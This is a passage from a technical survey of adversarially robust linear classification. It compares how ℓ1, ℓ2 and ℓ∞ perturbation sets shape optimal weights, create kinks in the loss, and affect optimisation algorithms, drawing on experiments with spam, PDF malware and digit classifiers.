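where the second step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. No linear rule can therefore make s(w) larger than ‖μ − z‖₂/σ.

The weights w = μ − z reach this limit if μ lies outside the ball. They make the second inequality an equality because w and μ − z point the same way. They also make the first an equality, because the ball is convex and z is its closest point to μ, so no point of the ball lies further in the direction of μ − z than z does. The best linear rule is thus

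$$w=\mu-z .$$

If μ lies inside the ball, the attacker can move both class means to the origin, and no rule does better than guessing.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved this result for a wide family of symmetric convex sets and for Gaussian noise with any covariance. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, restated it in terms of the projection.

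Nonlinear rules do no better than the linear rule. An attacker can always shift every positive example by −z and every negative example by z, which produces an ordinary classification problem with means μ − z and −(μ − z). The best possible classifier for that problem makes as many errors as the linear rule does under the worst attack. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) uses the same argument for ℓ∞ perturbations when one class is more common than the other.

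The formula concerns the error rate, whereas training usually minimises a smoother loss. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) shows that in this model, with equally likely classes and unlimited data, any loss that strictly decreases with the margin has the same best weight direction as the error rate. For weights of a fixed length, the noise in the margin is also fixed, so the average loss falls only if w·μ − ε‖w‖\* rises.

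### What each set does to the class mean

The projection has a simple form for each ball.

Projecting μ onto the ℓ∞ ball limits every coordinate to the range from −ε to ε. Subtracting this projection from μ moves coordinates with absolute value above ε towards zero by ε and sets the rest to zero, which deletes those features from the classifier. Statisticians call this operation soft thresholding. A deleted feature carries information about the class, but the attacker can shift it until both classes have the same mean, and then it contributes only noise.

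For the ℓ2 ball, the projection is a multiple of μ, so subtracting it shortens μ without changing its direction. The best robust rule is therefore the same as the best ordinary rule.

For the ℓ1 ball, the attacker reduces the largest coordinates first. The resulting rule caps all coordinates at a common level t and leaves smaller coordinates unchanged, with t chosen so that the total amount removed equals the budget ε.

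For μ = (3, 1, 1, 1), a radius of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 2, the ℓ∞ set gives weights (2, 0, 0, 0), the ℓ2 set gives (3, 1, 1, 1) up to scale, and the ℓ1 set gives (2, 1, 1, 1). The table shows each rule's error rate, first without an attack and then under the worst change in each set.

| Weights | No attack | ℓ1 changes | ℓ2 changes | ℓ∞ changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0, 0), best for ℓ∞ | 6.7% | 15.9% | 15.9% | **15.9%** |
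| (3, 1, 1, 1), best for ℓ2 | **4.2%** | 9.7% | **10.9%** | 19.3% |
| (2, 1, 1, 1), best for ℓ1 | 4.4% | **9.3%** | 11.5% | 22.5% |

Choosing the ℓ∞ rule over the ℓ2 rule reduces the error under ℓ∞ changes by 3.4 percentage points, but raises it by 2.5 points without an attack and by at least 5 points under ℓ1 or ℓ2 changes. The error rates of the ℓ1 and ℓ2 rules differ by less than one point except under ℓ∞ changes. The ℓ∞ rule errs equally often under all three attacks because it uses only one feature, and balls of equal radius allow the same change to any one feature.

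The radius affects how far the rules diverge. At a radius of 0.1, the ℓ∞ rule is (2.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9), and its boundary is less than 2 degrees from the ordinary one. At a radius of 1, the angle between the two boundaries is 30 degrees. The ℓ1 rule instead evens out the weights, and all four features have equal weight once the radius reaches 2. The ℓ2 rule keeps its direction until the radius reaches the length of μ, about 3.46, where classification becomes impossible.

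The ℓ2 ball has this property because its shape matches that of the noise. Bhagoji and colleagues show that a single rule is best at every radius whenever the uncertainty set has the same shape as the contours of the noise distribution. With spherical noise, the matching set is a Euclidean ball. If some features are noisier than others, or if their noise is correlated, the matching set is an ellipsoid, and protecting against perturbations in a Euclidean ball can change the direction of the boundary. The advantage of ℓ2 in the table therefore comes partly from the assumption that the noise is spherical.

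### When the shape makes no difference

If the class means differ in only one feature, all three sets produce the same rule and the same robust error. Dobriban and colleagues prove this for the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sets, whose norms agree along a single axis, and the projection formula gives the same answer for the ℓ1 set. The best rule uses only that feature, and the attacker reduces the distance from each class mean to the boundary by ε in every case.

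The rules also coincide if all the coordinates of μ are equal, since the three operations then affect every coordinate alike. The robust errors can still be very different. An example from Dan and colleagues compares two means of length 6 in 100 dimensions, with a noise standard deviation of 1. One mean lies along a single axis, and the other has every coordinate equal to 0.6. Without an attack, the best rule for either problem errs about once in a billion examples. Under ℓ∞ changes of radius 0.6, the error rate rises to about 1 in 30 million for the first mean and to 50 per cent for the second, where the attacker can cancel all 100 coordinates at once.

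### Unequal classes and a third class

Even the ℓ2 rule changes if one class is rarer than the other. Dobriban and colleagues show that its direction stays the same but its boundary moves further towards the rare class. In one of their examples, 20 per cent of inputs are positive, μ has length 1, the noise has standard deviation 1 and the ℓ2 radius is 0.5. Measured along μ, the ordinary boundary lies at 0.69 and the robust boundary at 1.39, beyond the mean of the positive class. Without any attack, the ordinary rule misses about 38 per cent of the positive examples and the robust rule about 65 per cent. Much of this increase would not show in the overall error rate, because most inputs are negative.

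Adding a third class can make the best rule change abruptly. Dobriban and colleagues place three Gaussian classes along a line and consider rules that assign the middle class to a slab between two parallel boundaries. If the slab is less than 2ε wide, every point in it is within ε of a boundary, so the attacker can defeat every correct prediction of the middle class. Removing the slab then loses no accuracy under attack and enlarges the regions assigned to the outer classes. The best rule of this kind therefore either makes the slab wider than 2ε or never predicts the middle class, and a small change in the class frequencies can switch it from one to the other. Dobriban and colleagues conjecture that no other kind of rule does better, but prove this only in some cases.

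### Sparse and evenly spread weights

In both the two-point and the Gaussian examples, the ℓ∞ set favours sparse weights, many of which are zero, and the ℓ1 set favours evenly spread weights. Designers of spam and malware filters had already recommended even weights on heuristic grounds. If one word contributes 10 points to an email's spam score, a spammer can remove those points by changing that word. If ten words contribute 1 point each, the spammer has to change all ten.

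*On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* tested this idea by training support vector machines with different penalties and then attacking them with full knowledge of their weights. It measures the evenness of d weights by

$$E=\frac{\|w\|_1}{d\,\|w\|_\infty},$$

which is 1 if all the weights have the same absolute value and 1/d if only one is non-zero. In the Gaussian example, E is 0.25 for the ℓ∞ rule, 0.5 for the ℓ2 rule and 0.625 for the ℓ1 rule.

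The experiments used three data sets:

- **Spam.** The source was a 2007 collection of about 25,000 legitimate and 50,000 spam emails. The classifier used 200 features, each recording whether a particular term was present, and the attacker could add or remove terms.
- **Malicious PDF files.** There were about 5,500 legitimate and 6,000 malicious files, which the classifier described by the counts of 114 keywords. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removal might break the file.
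- **Handwritten digits.** The task was to tell 8s from 9s in MNIST images.

For each task, the experimenters drew 500 examples of each class, trained the classifiers on half of the total, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over five repetitions. On the spam and PDF data, they measured how well each classifier detected malicious examples as the attacker changed more features, at a false-positive rate of 10 per cent.

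The machine with an ℓ∞ penalty on its weights, which corresponds in theory to ℓ1 attacks, lost accuracy most slowly on both tasks. A compromise penalty combining the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms of the weights protected somewhat less but set many more weights to zero, which reduces the computation a filter needs. The digit experiment also included ℓ2 attacks. On the image of a 9 that the paper shows, the ℓ∞ and compromise penalties held up better against ℓ1 changes, while the standard machine and one with a mixed ℓ1 and squared ℓ2 penalty held up better against ℓ2 changes.

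The results agree with the theory but don't test it in isolation, because the experimenters tuned each machine with a score that rewarded evenness and sparsity as well as accuracy. The penalty was therefore not the only influence on the weights. The digit comparison also relies on a single image. The attacks differ from the ℓ1 ball because a spammer can change a 0/1 feature by only 1. The spammer therefore cannot use the whole budget on the feature with the largest weight, and instead changes the features with the largest weights one after another. Evenly spread weights still help, because they keep the sum of the largest weights small.

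On the PDF data, the classifier trained with the compromise penalty was more secure than the standard machine, although its weights were less even. The paper attributes this to the fact that the attacker could not remove keywords. E treats all weights alike, but an attacker who can only add keywords can exploit only the weights that make a file look more legitimate.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, applied the same principle to Drebin, a linear detector of Android malware that checks for features such as permission to send text messages. Their training method spreads the weights more evenly, which made the detector harder to evade and only slightly reduced its detection rate when there was no attack. None of these experiments included ℓ∞ attacks, for which, according to the theory, a classifier should instead have a few large weights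 on the most informative features.

### Rules of any shape

A neural network can have a curved decision boundary, so its best robust rule may not resemble any of the linear ones. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, consider the extreme case of a classifier that can assign the two labels to any regions, and ask how far robust training can move the boundary from that of the Bayes classifier. The Bayes classifier gives each point its more likely label, which is the best rule when there is no attacker.

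Their answer holds for any norm. Within any bounded part of the input space, let D be the largest distance from a point in the positive region of either classifier to the positive region of the other. Then

$$D\le C_0\sqrt{\varepsilon}\quad\text{or}\quad D\le C_1\varepsilon ,$$

depending on the boundary of the Bayes classifier. The first bound allows boundaries with corners. The second requires a boundary that is regular with respect to the chosen norm. For the ℓ2 norm, this means a smooth boundary without arbitrarily sharp bends. For the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, it also allows certain shapes with flat sides, including the norm's own ball. A Bayes classifier whose positive region is a hypercube therefore qualifies for the stronger bound under ℓ∞ changes but not under ℓ2 changes.

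The theorem also requires the two class densities to vary smoothly enough near the boundary and to separate at a steady rate on either side of it. Otherwise, both labels could be almost equally likely across a wide region, and a small radius could move the boundary a long way with little increase in error.

Morris and Murray had earlier given a bound proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)), which is weak in high dimensions. For d = 10 features and a radius of ε = 0.01, this factor is about 0.68, compared with 0.1 for √ε and 0.01 for ε. The constants in the new bounds still depend on the number of features, but typically only polynomially. Morris and colleagues also give examples indicating that neither the √ε rate nor the ε rate can be improved.

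The Gaussian example fits the stronger bound. Its Bayes boundary is flat, which counts as regular for every norm, and the angle between the ℓ∞ boundary and the Bayes boundary shrinks in proportion to ε when ε is small. The example also shows the theorem's limits. At a radius of 1 the angle was 30 degrees, and no flexible classifier could have avoided the loss of accuracy, because the linear rule was already the best possible rule. Morris and colleagues interpret their result as evidence that flexible classifiers can be both robust and accurate. The result supports this for radii that are small compared with the distance between the classes, but the constants are unspecified, so it is unclear how small the radii must be.

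The bounds describe the best possible rule, not one that a network learns from data. A second theorem covers finite training sets, but it requires on the order of ε^(−Cd) examples, where C is between 1.5 and 3. For ten features (d = 10) and a radius of ε = 0.1, this is between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ examples, ignoring constant factors. The theorem also treats only one norm at a time, and the requirements of different norms can conflict when boundaries are curved.

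## Why is the Euclidean case differentiable, and how much does that help?

Most training algorithms repeatedly compute the gradient of the loss and move the weights a small step against it. This works best when the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient exists everywhere and changes gradually. In the robust loss h(m − ε‖w‖\*), the margin m is smooth in the weights, and h is smooth for the logistic loss, so any kink must come from the dual norm. The dual norm for the ℓ2 set has a single kink, at w = 0. The dual norms for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ sets have many more, and training tends to push the weights towards them.

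### When the worst change is unique

The dual norm has a gradient exactly where the attacker has only one worst change. To see why, let u be a point of the unit ball at which w·u is largest, so that −yεu is a worst change to an example with label y. If the weights move from w to v, the point u still lies in the ball, and so

$$\|v\|_*\ \ge\ v\cdot u\ =\ \|w\|_*+u\cdot(v-w).$$

The right side describes a plane with slope u that touches the graph of the dual norm at w and never rises above it. If two different points u and u′ both give the largest value, two such planes with different slopes touch the graph at w, so the graph has a kink there.

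Now suppose u is the only best point for w, and let u_v be a best point for v. Swapping v and w in the inequality gives ‖v‖\* ≤ ‖w‖\* + u_v·(v − w). As v approaches w, u_v must approach u, since any other limit would be another best point for w. The upper and lower bounds therefore have the same slope in the limit, so the gradient at w exists and equals u.

Geometrically, the attacker slides a hyperplane perpendicular to w outwards until it is about to leave the ball. The hyperplane last touches a round ball at a single point. If the ball has flat faces and the hyperplane is parallel to a face or an edge, it can last touch the ball along that whole face or edge, where every point is an equally bad perturbation.

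| Uncertainty set | Gradient of the dual norm | Weights with no gradient |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 ball | the sign of the largest weight, and 0 for all others | two or more weights tie for the largest absolute value |
| ℓ2 ball | w/‖w‖₂ | w = 0 only |
| ℓ∞ ball | the sign of every weight | at least one weight is zero |

For w = (4, 3), the gradients of the dual norms for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations are (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 1), respectively. At w = (4, 0), an ℓ∞ attacker has to move the first feature by the full radius but can move the second by any amount within the radius, because it does not affect the score. As the second weight passes through zero, the slope of the dual norm in that weight jumps from −1 to +1. At w = (3, 3), the weights are tied, so an ℓ1 attacker can split the perturbation between the two features in any proportion.

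Averaging over the training examples does not smooth out these kinks. With the logistic loss, the gradient of the average robust loss, where it exists, is

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n p_i\,(y_ix_i-\varepsilon u),\qquad p_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,m_i-\varepsilon\|w\|_*}} .$$

The vector u is the same for every example and every pᵢ is positive, so the kinks add up rather than cancel. The hinge loss also has kinks wherever an example's robust margin is exactly 1, so a support vector machine trained against ℓ2 perturbations is not smooth either.

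### Why solutions lie at the kinks

A randomly drawn weight vector almost never has an exact zero or an exact tie, so one might expect the kinks to be harmless. But the minimum of the loss is often at one of them. Setting the gradient to zero gives

$$a=\varepsilon u,\qquad\text{where}\quad a=\frac{\sum_i p_i\,y_ix_i}{\sum_i p_i}.$$

The vector a is a weighted average of the training inputs, with the sign of each negative example reversed. At a kink, the condition only requires that at least one worst-case u satisfy the equation.

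For the ℓ∞ set, a feature can have a non-zero weight only if its entry in a is exactly ε or −ε, but it can have zero weight if its entry lies anywhere between those values. A weakly informative feature therefore gets a weight of exactly zero, which usually stays zero if the data change slightly. For the ℓ1 set, a feature whose weight is below the largest must have an entry of exactly zero in a. Features that tie for the largest weight can have a range of entries, as long as the signs match the weights and the absolute values sum to ε, so ties also usually survive small changes in the data. The ℓ2 condition allows no such range unless w = 0, because w otherwise determines u completely.

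In the earlier two-point example, the ℓ∞ rule was at a kink because one weight was zero, and the ℓ1 rule was at a kink because two weights were equal. Kinks are common but not inevitable. In the Gaussian example, neither rule was at a kink when the radius was small.

A kink makes it harder for gradient descent to converge because the slope does not shrink as the weights approach it. For example, on the function |w| with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent starting from 0.05 moves to −0.05, then back to 0.05, and so on. It converges only if the step size is reduced over time. Near a smooth minimum, the slope tends to zero, so the steps shrink even when the step size is fixed.

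### The exception at zero

If all the weights are zero, no change to the input affects the score, so every perturbation in the ball is a worst case. The ℓ2 norm has no gradient at the origin because its graph is a cone with its tip there.

How often this matters depends on whether w = 0 can be the solution. Suppose the classifier has no offset, and let z̄ be the plain average of yᵢxᵢ. At w = 0 every margin is zero, where the logistic loss has a slope of −1/2. If the weights start to move in a direction v, the average robust loss changes at the rate

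$$-\tfrac12\big(v\cdot\bar z-\varepsilon\|v\|_*\big).$$

The loss is convex, so w = 0 is optimal exactly when this rate is non-negative for every v, that is, when v·z̄ ≤ ε‖v‖\* for every v. The largest value of v·z̄ over vectors with ‖v‖\* ≤ 1 is the dual of the dual norm of z̄, which is the original norm. Hence

$$w=0\ \text{is optimal}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \Big\|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_ix_i\Big\|\le\varepsilon,$$

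with the norm of the uncertainty set on the left. The derivation only needs a loss with the same negative slope for every example at margin zero, so the hinge loss has the same threshold. With an offset, the same argument for the logistic loss replaces z̄ by half the difference between the two class means, whatever the class proportions. Zero weights are then optimal once the attacker can move both class means to their midpoint.

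Ribeiro and colleagues give the corresponding condition for regression, and for outputs of ±1 their formula reduces to the one above. They use it to choose a default radius just large enough that training on pure noise usually returns zero weights. The three norms scale differently. With 1,000 examples, 100 independent features of unit variance and random labels, the norm of z̄ is typically about 0.09 in ℓ∞, 0.32 in ℓ2 and 2.5 in ℓ1. With a radius somewhat above the value for the chosen norm, training on such data would usually return zero weights.

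At small radii the weights instead grow without limit. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, studied the exponential loss e^(−m), which behaves like the logistic loss at large margins. If the radius is below the largest at which some linear classifier can still classify every perturbed training point correctly, the robust loss can come arbitrarily close to zero, but no finite weights bring it to zero. Above that radius a finite minimiser exists, and it also minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the dual norm of the weights, with a coefficient that depends on the radius.

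A one-feature example has all three regimes. Suppose two positive examples lie at 1 and 3, and the classifier has no offset and uses the logistic loss. If ε is below 1, the best weight is infinite. At ε = 1.5 it is about 0.91. Once ε reaches 2, the average of the two inputs, the best weight is zero.

The ℓ2 term also causes problems near zero because its gradient, w/‖w‖₂, has length 1 however short w is, so a small sideways step can turn the gradient sharply. If w has length 0.01, a sideways step of 0.01 turns it by 45 degrees. Li, Fang and colleagues avoid this problem by showing that gradient descent leaves the origin and stays away. At w = 0, the first step uses the unaltered examples. If the perturbation radius is smaller than the largest ℓ2 radius a linear classifier can withstand, every later step has a positive component along the most robust direction, so the weights never return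 to zero.

### A smooth problem is not always an easier one

Kinks do not make a problem intractable. All three robust problems are convex for linear classifiers, so general-purpose solvers can find the global minimum with or without a gradient. With the hinge loss we can write all three in the same form by adding a variable ξᵢ for each example's loss, as Xu and colleagues do for their robust support vector machine, and a variable t for the dual norm:

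$$\min_{w,b,\xi,t}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\xi_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \xi_i\ge 1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)+\varepsilon t,\quad \xi_i\ge0,\quad \|w\|_*\le t .$$

Everything here is linear except the last constraint. For the ℓ1 set, that constraint requires every weight to lie between −t and t, which amounts to 2d linear inequalities. For the ℓ∞ set, we add a bound aⱼ on the absolute value of each weight and require the bounds to sum to at most t. Both problems are therefore linear programmes. For the ℓ2 set, the constraint requires (w, t) to lie in a round cone, which gives a second-order cone programme. Linear programmes are a special case of second-order cone programmes, so the ℓ2 norm, the smoothest of the three, leads to the more general problem class.

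Flat faces can speed up an algorithm. Suppose we minimise a linear function with a gradient of length 1 over a disc of radius 1. Moving 0.1 along the edge from the best point raises the function by only 0.005, so points with nearly the best value can still be fairly far from the solution. On a square with a diagonal parallel to the gradient, moving the same distance along an edge from the best corner raises the function by 0.07. Optimisation researchers call such a corner a sharp minimum. When the minimum is sharp, an algorithm can shrink its steps by a constant factor each time and still reach the solution, with an error that falls geometrically.

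Li, Chen and So (2020), in *Fast Epigraphical Projection-based Incremental Algorithms for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Support Vector Machine*, used this property for the hinge loss. Their attacker, like that of Blanchet and colleagues, moves fractions of examples within a total budget, but can also flip labels, using part of that budget. For attacks measured in the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm, the error of their algorithms falls geometrically with the number of passes k through the data. For ℓ2, they prove this only under an extra regularity condition, and otherwise guarantee only an error of order 1/√k. If the objective also includes a squared penalty on the weights, the guarantee is of order 1/k for ℓ1 and ℓ∞, and for ℓ2 under the condition, but remains 1/√k for ℓ2 without it. They do not show that ℓ2 is slower when the condition fails, since the growth property behind the faster rates might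 still hold. Their results also concern a total budget rather than a separate one for each example. Still, the roundness of the ℓ2 ball does not automatically help with a hinge loss.

A tractable problem can still be slow to solve. Ribeiro and colleagues used genetic data from 504 lines of wheat, with 55,067 features, to fit a regression that is robust to ℓ∞ perturbations. A general convex solver had not finished after a day, whereas their algorithm took less than five minutes.

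### Moving the kink into a constraint

For the logistic loss, Ribeiro and colleagues obtain a smooth objective for every norm by adding one variable t and one constraint:

$$\min_{w,t}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n h(m_i-\rho t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho t\ge\varepsilon\|w\|_* .$$

The constant ρ sets the scale of t. Since h never increases with the margin, raising t beyond what the constraint requires cannot lower the loss. We can therefore set ρt = ε‖w‖\*, which recovers the original problem. The norm no longer appears in the objective, so the objective has a gradient everywhere, including at w = 0, and the kinks move to the boundary of the feasible region.

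Projected gradient descent can solve this version. Each iteration takes an ordinary gradient step in (w, t) and, if the result violates the constraint, projects it onto the nearest point that satisfies the constraint. The shape of the uncertainty set affects only the projection. If ρ = ε = 1 and a gradient step ends at w = (4, 1) and t = 1, the projections are as follows.

| Uncertainty set | Constraint | Projected weights | Projected t |
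|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 ball | largest absolute weight ≤ t | (2.5, 1) | 2.5 |
| ℓ2 ball | length of w ≤ t | (2.49, 0.62) | 2.56 |
| ℓ∞ ball | sum of absolute weights ≤ t | (2.5, 0) | 2.5 |

These three operations (capping, shortening and soft thresholding) also produced the best rules for two Gaussian classes. They let the algorithm reach exact zeros and ties instead of jumping back and forth across them.

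For the ℓ2 set, the projection has a closed formula that takes time proportional to the number of features d. For the ℓ∞ set, the algorithm must first find how much to subtract. Ribeiro and colleagues do this by sorting the weights, which takes time of order d log d. Li, Chen and So use a selection method that avoids a full sort and takes linear time, and they derive the projection for the ℓ1 set from the same routine.

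This difference rarely matters when each step uses the whole training set. Computing the gradient takes about nd operations, or 47 million for MNIST's 60,000 images of 784 pixels each, while sorting 784 weights takes a few thousand. The difference matters more for stochastic methods, which use one example per step and project every time. In Ribeiro and colleagues' implementation, the running time of the stochastic methods rose quickly with problem size, partly because the projection code was slow.

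The gain from a smooth objective is much larger. The next table gives the worst-case rates that Ribeiro and colleagues list for methods that use the full training set, where k is the number of steps. The last column ignores all constants, so it only indicates how the rates compare.

| Method | Excess loss after k steps | Steps to reach 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on the original loss, ℓ∞ set | 1/√k | 100 million |
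| Projected gradient descent on the new problem | 1/k | 10,000 |
| The same with momentum | 1/k² | 100 |

The last two rates apply to both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sets, because the new objective is smooth for both. After the reformulation, the ℓ2 set's only remaining advantage is its simpler projection. The constants in these rates grow with the distance from the starting point to the solution. If the best weights are infinite, the rates need a correction, usually by logarithmic factors.

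The experiments agree with the theory, but for classification, Ribeiro and colleagues measured convergence only for the ℓ∞ set, at a radius of 0.01. Their methods reduced the excess loss faster than gradient descent on the original loss. On MNIST, SAGA, a stochastic method that stores past gradients to reduce noise, appeared to converge geometrically, which is better than its general guarantee. These measurements show the benefit of removing the ℓ∞ kinks, but they do not show whether ℓ2 training is faster.

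The same reformulation does not make their regression problem smooth. Ordinary gradient descent on the nonsmooth loss reached an excess loss of about 10⁻⁶ after 10,000 iterations, while a method designed for the problem reached 10⁻¹⁰ in 100 iterations, with similar computation per iteration.

### Gradient descent on the original ℓ∞ loss

Many practitioners run gradient descent directly on the robust loss, and the kinks can seriously hinder it. Feng and Paudice study gradient descent with a constant step size for logistic regression under ℓ∞ changes. They prove that for any radius ε between 0 and 2, and any sufficiently large number of steps T, there is a training set on which the robust loss after T steps exceeds a positive constant that depends only on ε. This holds for every step size, even though some linear classifier labels all the training points correctly under every allowed change.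 If training on the same data continues forever, the loss rises infinitely often.

The training set is a single positive example. One feature has the value 2, and 16T⁴ others have the value 1/(4T²). These small values are below the radius, so an attacker can flip their signs, and the best weights for those features are zero. Gradient descent cannot settle at zero. The first step makes all of these weights slightly positive, the second pushes them well below zero, and the third pushes them back. Each weight reduces the robust margin only a little, but together they can reduce it by more than the large feature adds.

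At a radius of 1, the smallest number of steps the theorem covers is 65. The example then has about 286 million small features, each equal to 1/16,900, and the loss starts at 0.69. The proof distinguishes large steps from small ones.

- With a step size above about 0.015, the oscillation dominates, and the loss after 65 steps is at least about 16.
- With a smaller step size, the large feature contributes too slowly. It adds at most 0.015 to the margin per step, or 0.98 in total, so the loss is still above 0.31.

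Wu and colleagues, cited by Feng and Paudice, showed that the loss of ordinary logistic regression on separable data eventually decreases at every step, even with a large step size. With a step size proportional to T, the loss falls to order 1/T² after T steps, up to logarithmic factors. Neither property holds in general for ℓ∞ adversarial training. The increases in the adversarial loss also occur between weights where the gradient exists, so choosing a different slope at the kinks would not remove them.

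The theorem constructs a new training set for each T, with more features as T grows. For a fixed training set that some linear classifier can separate robustly, Feng and Paudice prove that the loss tends to zero at a rate of about 1/t after t steps, for any constant step size. However, the guarantee does not hold uniformly over such training sets. The construction is extreme, but its main ingredient is plausible, since text and genetic data often have very many features that are each too weak to survive an attack.

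The reformulation avoids the problem on this training set. For projected gradient descent with ρ = √5 and a step size of 0.4, the standard convergence bound guarantees a robust loss of at most 0.22 after 65 steps. Direct gradient descent cannot get the loss down to even 0.31 with any step size. The bound compares the algorithm with a classifier that uses only the large feature, so it does not depend on the number of small features, and it tends to zero as the number of steps T grows. The failure therefore comes from applying gradient descent to the kinked loss, not from the ℓ∞ problem itself.

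### Which of these results hold for ℓ2?

Feng and Paudice write that most of their results extend to other norms, but that the results on the missing uniform rate and the repeated increases rely on properties of ℓ∞. With an ℓ2 uncertainty set on their training set, the gradient always points along the single example x, which has length √5. The weights therefore stay on one line, and the loss falls at every step for any step size and any radius below √5. At a radius of 1 and a step size of 1, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.22 in one step. The comparison with ℓ∞ covers only the algorithm's behaviour, because the attacks differ in strength. An ℓ2 ball that covered the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 would need a radius of 16,900 here, and no classifier could withstand it.

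For ℓ2 changes, Li, Fang and colleagues prove a uniform guarantee for direct gradient descent. Suppose every input has length at most 1, and let γ be the largest ℓ2 radius that a linear classifier can withstand on the training set. If ε is below γ, the robust exponential loss after t steps is at most of order

$$\frac{\log^2 t}{t\,\eta\,(\gamma-\varepsilon)^2},$$

where η is a sufficiently small constant step size. They add that the analysis extends to the logistic loss. The number of features appears neither in this bound nor in the limit on η, which is about 0.11 for γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25. The guarantee weakens as the radius approaches γ, but adding many weak features cannot make it worse if γ stays the same.

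Feng and Paudice say that the earlier analysis by Li, Fang and colleagues requires steps that are exponentially small in the square root of the number of features. That restriction applies to ℓ∞ perturbations, not to the ℓ2 theorem. Feng and Paudice also cite faster methods for finding robust classifiers, but the analysis of those methods excludes ℓ∞ attacks.

| Result for direct gradient descent | ℓ∞ set | ℓ2 set |
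|---|---|---|
| Loss tends to zero on a fixed, robustly separable training set | yes, for any constant step size | yes, with a proved rate for small constant steps |
| One rate for all training sets with the same γ and bounded inputs | no | yes, for small constant steps |
| Loss can rise infinitely often | yes | not shown |

The main open question for ℓ2 is whether step sizes that grow with T can speed up adversarial training as they do ordinary training. The theorem of Li, Fang and colleagues covers only step sizes below its limit, and the counterexample of Feng and Paudice does not apply.

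## What is lost by choosing the Euclidean ball?

The ball's roundness makes the ℓ2 loss smooth, but it also causes most of the ball's drawbacks. A round set has no corners that would push weights to exactly zero, and it cannot set a separate limit for each feature. Sometimes this does no harm. For two Gaussian classes with spherical noise, protecting against ℓ2 changes left the direction of the best rule unchanged, but real features and disturbances are rarely so symmetric.

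### Weights that shrink but rarely vanish

Ribeiro and colleagues liken regression that guards against ℓ2 perturbations to ridge regression, and regression that guards against ℓ∞ perturbations to the lasso. Ridge regression adds a penalty on the sum of the squared coefficients to least squares, and the lasso adds one on the sum of their absolute values. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, and least squares gives coefficients of 3, 1 and 0.5. A ridge penalty that halves the first coefficient also halves the others, which leaves 1.5, 0.5 and 0.25. A lasso penalty that lowers the first coefficient by 1 leaves 2, 0 and 0.

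Zero coefficients are useful when each feature costs money to measure, or when someone has to read and check the rule. In the wheat data described earlier, ℓ∞ training at the default radius predicted about as well as the lasso, the standard sparse method, without cross-validation, which tries many penalties on held-out data. Its R², the share of the variation that the predictions explain, was 0.35, compared with 0.38 for the lasso, and the ranges of uncertainty overlap almost entirely (0.27 to 0.46 and 0.27 to 0.41). An ℓ2 set would typically leave all 55,067 coefficients non-zero.

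Dense weights are better when the information is spread thinly over many features. Take two Gaussian classes with 100 features, class means of ±0.3 in each feature and a noise standard deviation of 1. A rule that weights all the features equally misclassifies 0.13 per cent of inputs, while one that uses only ten of them misclassifies 17 per cent. Under ℓ2 perturbations of length 1, these error rates rise to 2.3 per cent and 52 per cent.

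Whether small weights do harm depends on the disturbance. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019) prove a result for each case in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, assuming Gaussian classes and ℓ∞ attackers who must leave the true label unchanged. In the first, all d features are equally informative, and the classifier is the best one that uses only half of them. Its ordinary error rate is within 10 percentage points of the optimum, but changes of order 1/√d per feature defeat it on more than 95 per cent of inputs. The attacker lowers the features that the classifier uses and raises the ones it ignores, so the true label stays the same.

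In the second result, most features are irrelevant, and the classifier has the correct weights plus a tiny weight on each irrelevant feature. Suppose the correct weights have length 4, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and 10,000 irrelevant features each get a weight of 0.01. These extra weights hardly change the ordinary error rate. The average margin is 16, but an ℓ∞ perturbation that changes every irrelevant feature by 0.32 can lower the score by 32, which flips nearly every correct prediction. The extra weights are almost harmless against ℓ2 perturbations because they reduce the average distance to the boundary only from 4 to 3.88. Training with an ℓ2 set therefore penalizes them very little, which is a problem only if the disturbance can change many features at once.

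### Covering a hypercube with a ball

An ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 allows all the values of a 32×32 colour image to change together by only about 2.3 brightness steps each, compared with eight in the usual ℓ∞ ball. Random noise that shifts each value by between −8 and +8 steps has an ℓ2 length of about 1.0, twice that radius. An ℓ2 ball needs a radius of 1.74 to contain the whole ℓ∞ ball, but it then allows a single value to change by more than its full range.

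For a linear classifier, the ℓ2 radius needed to protect against ℓ∞ perturbations depends on the weights. An ℓ∞ change of radius 8/255 lowers the margin by at most 8/255 times ‖w‖₁. If only k weights are non-zero, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives ‖w‖₁ ≤ √k ‖w‖₂, so an ℓ2 radius of √k × 8/255 is enough. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore protects against the whole ℓ∞ ball if at most 254 weights are non-zero. For dense weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution, the ℓ2 radius would have to be about 1.39. Training with ℓ2 perturbations rarely produces weights sparse enough for the smaller radius to suffice.

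Another remedy is to limit each entry as well as the total length. If δ must satisfy both ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ c, the largest drop in the margin is

$$\min_{u+v=w}\ \big(\varepsilon\|u\|_2+c\,\|v\|_1\big).$$

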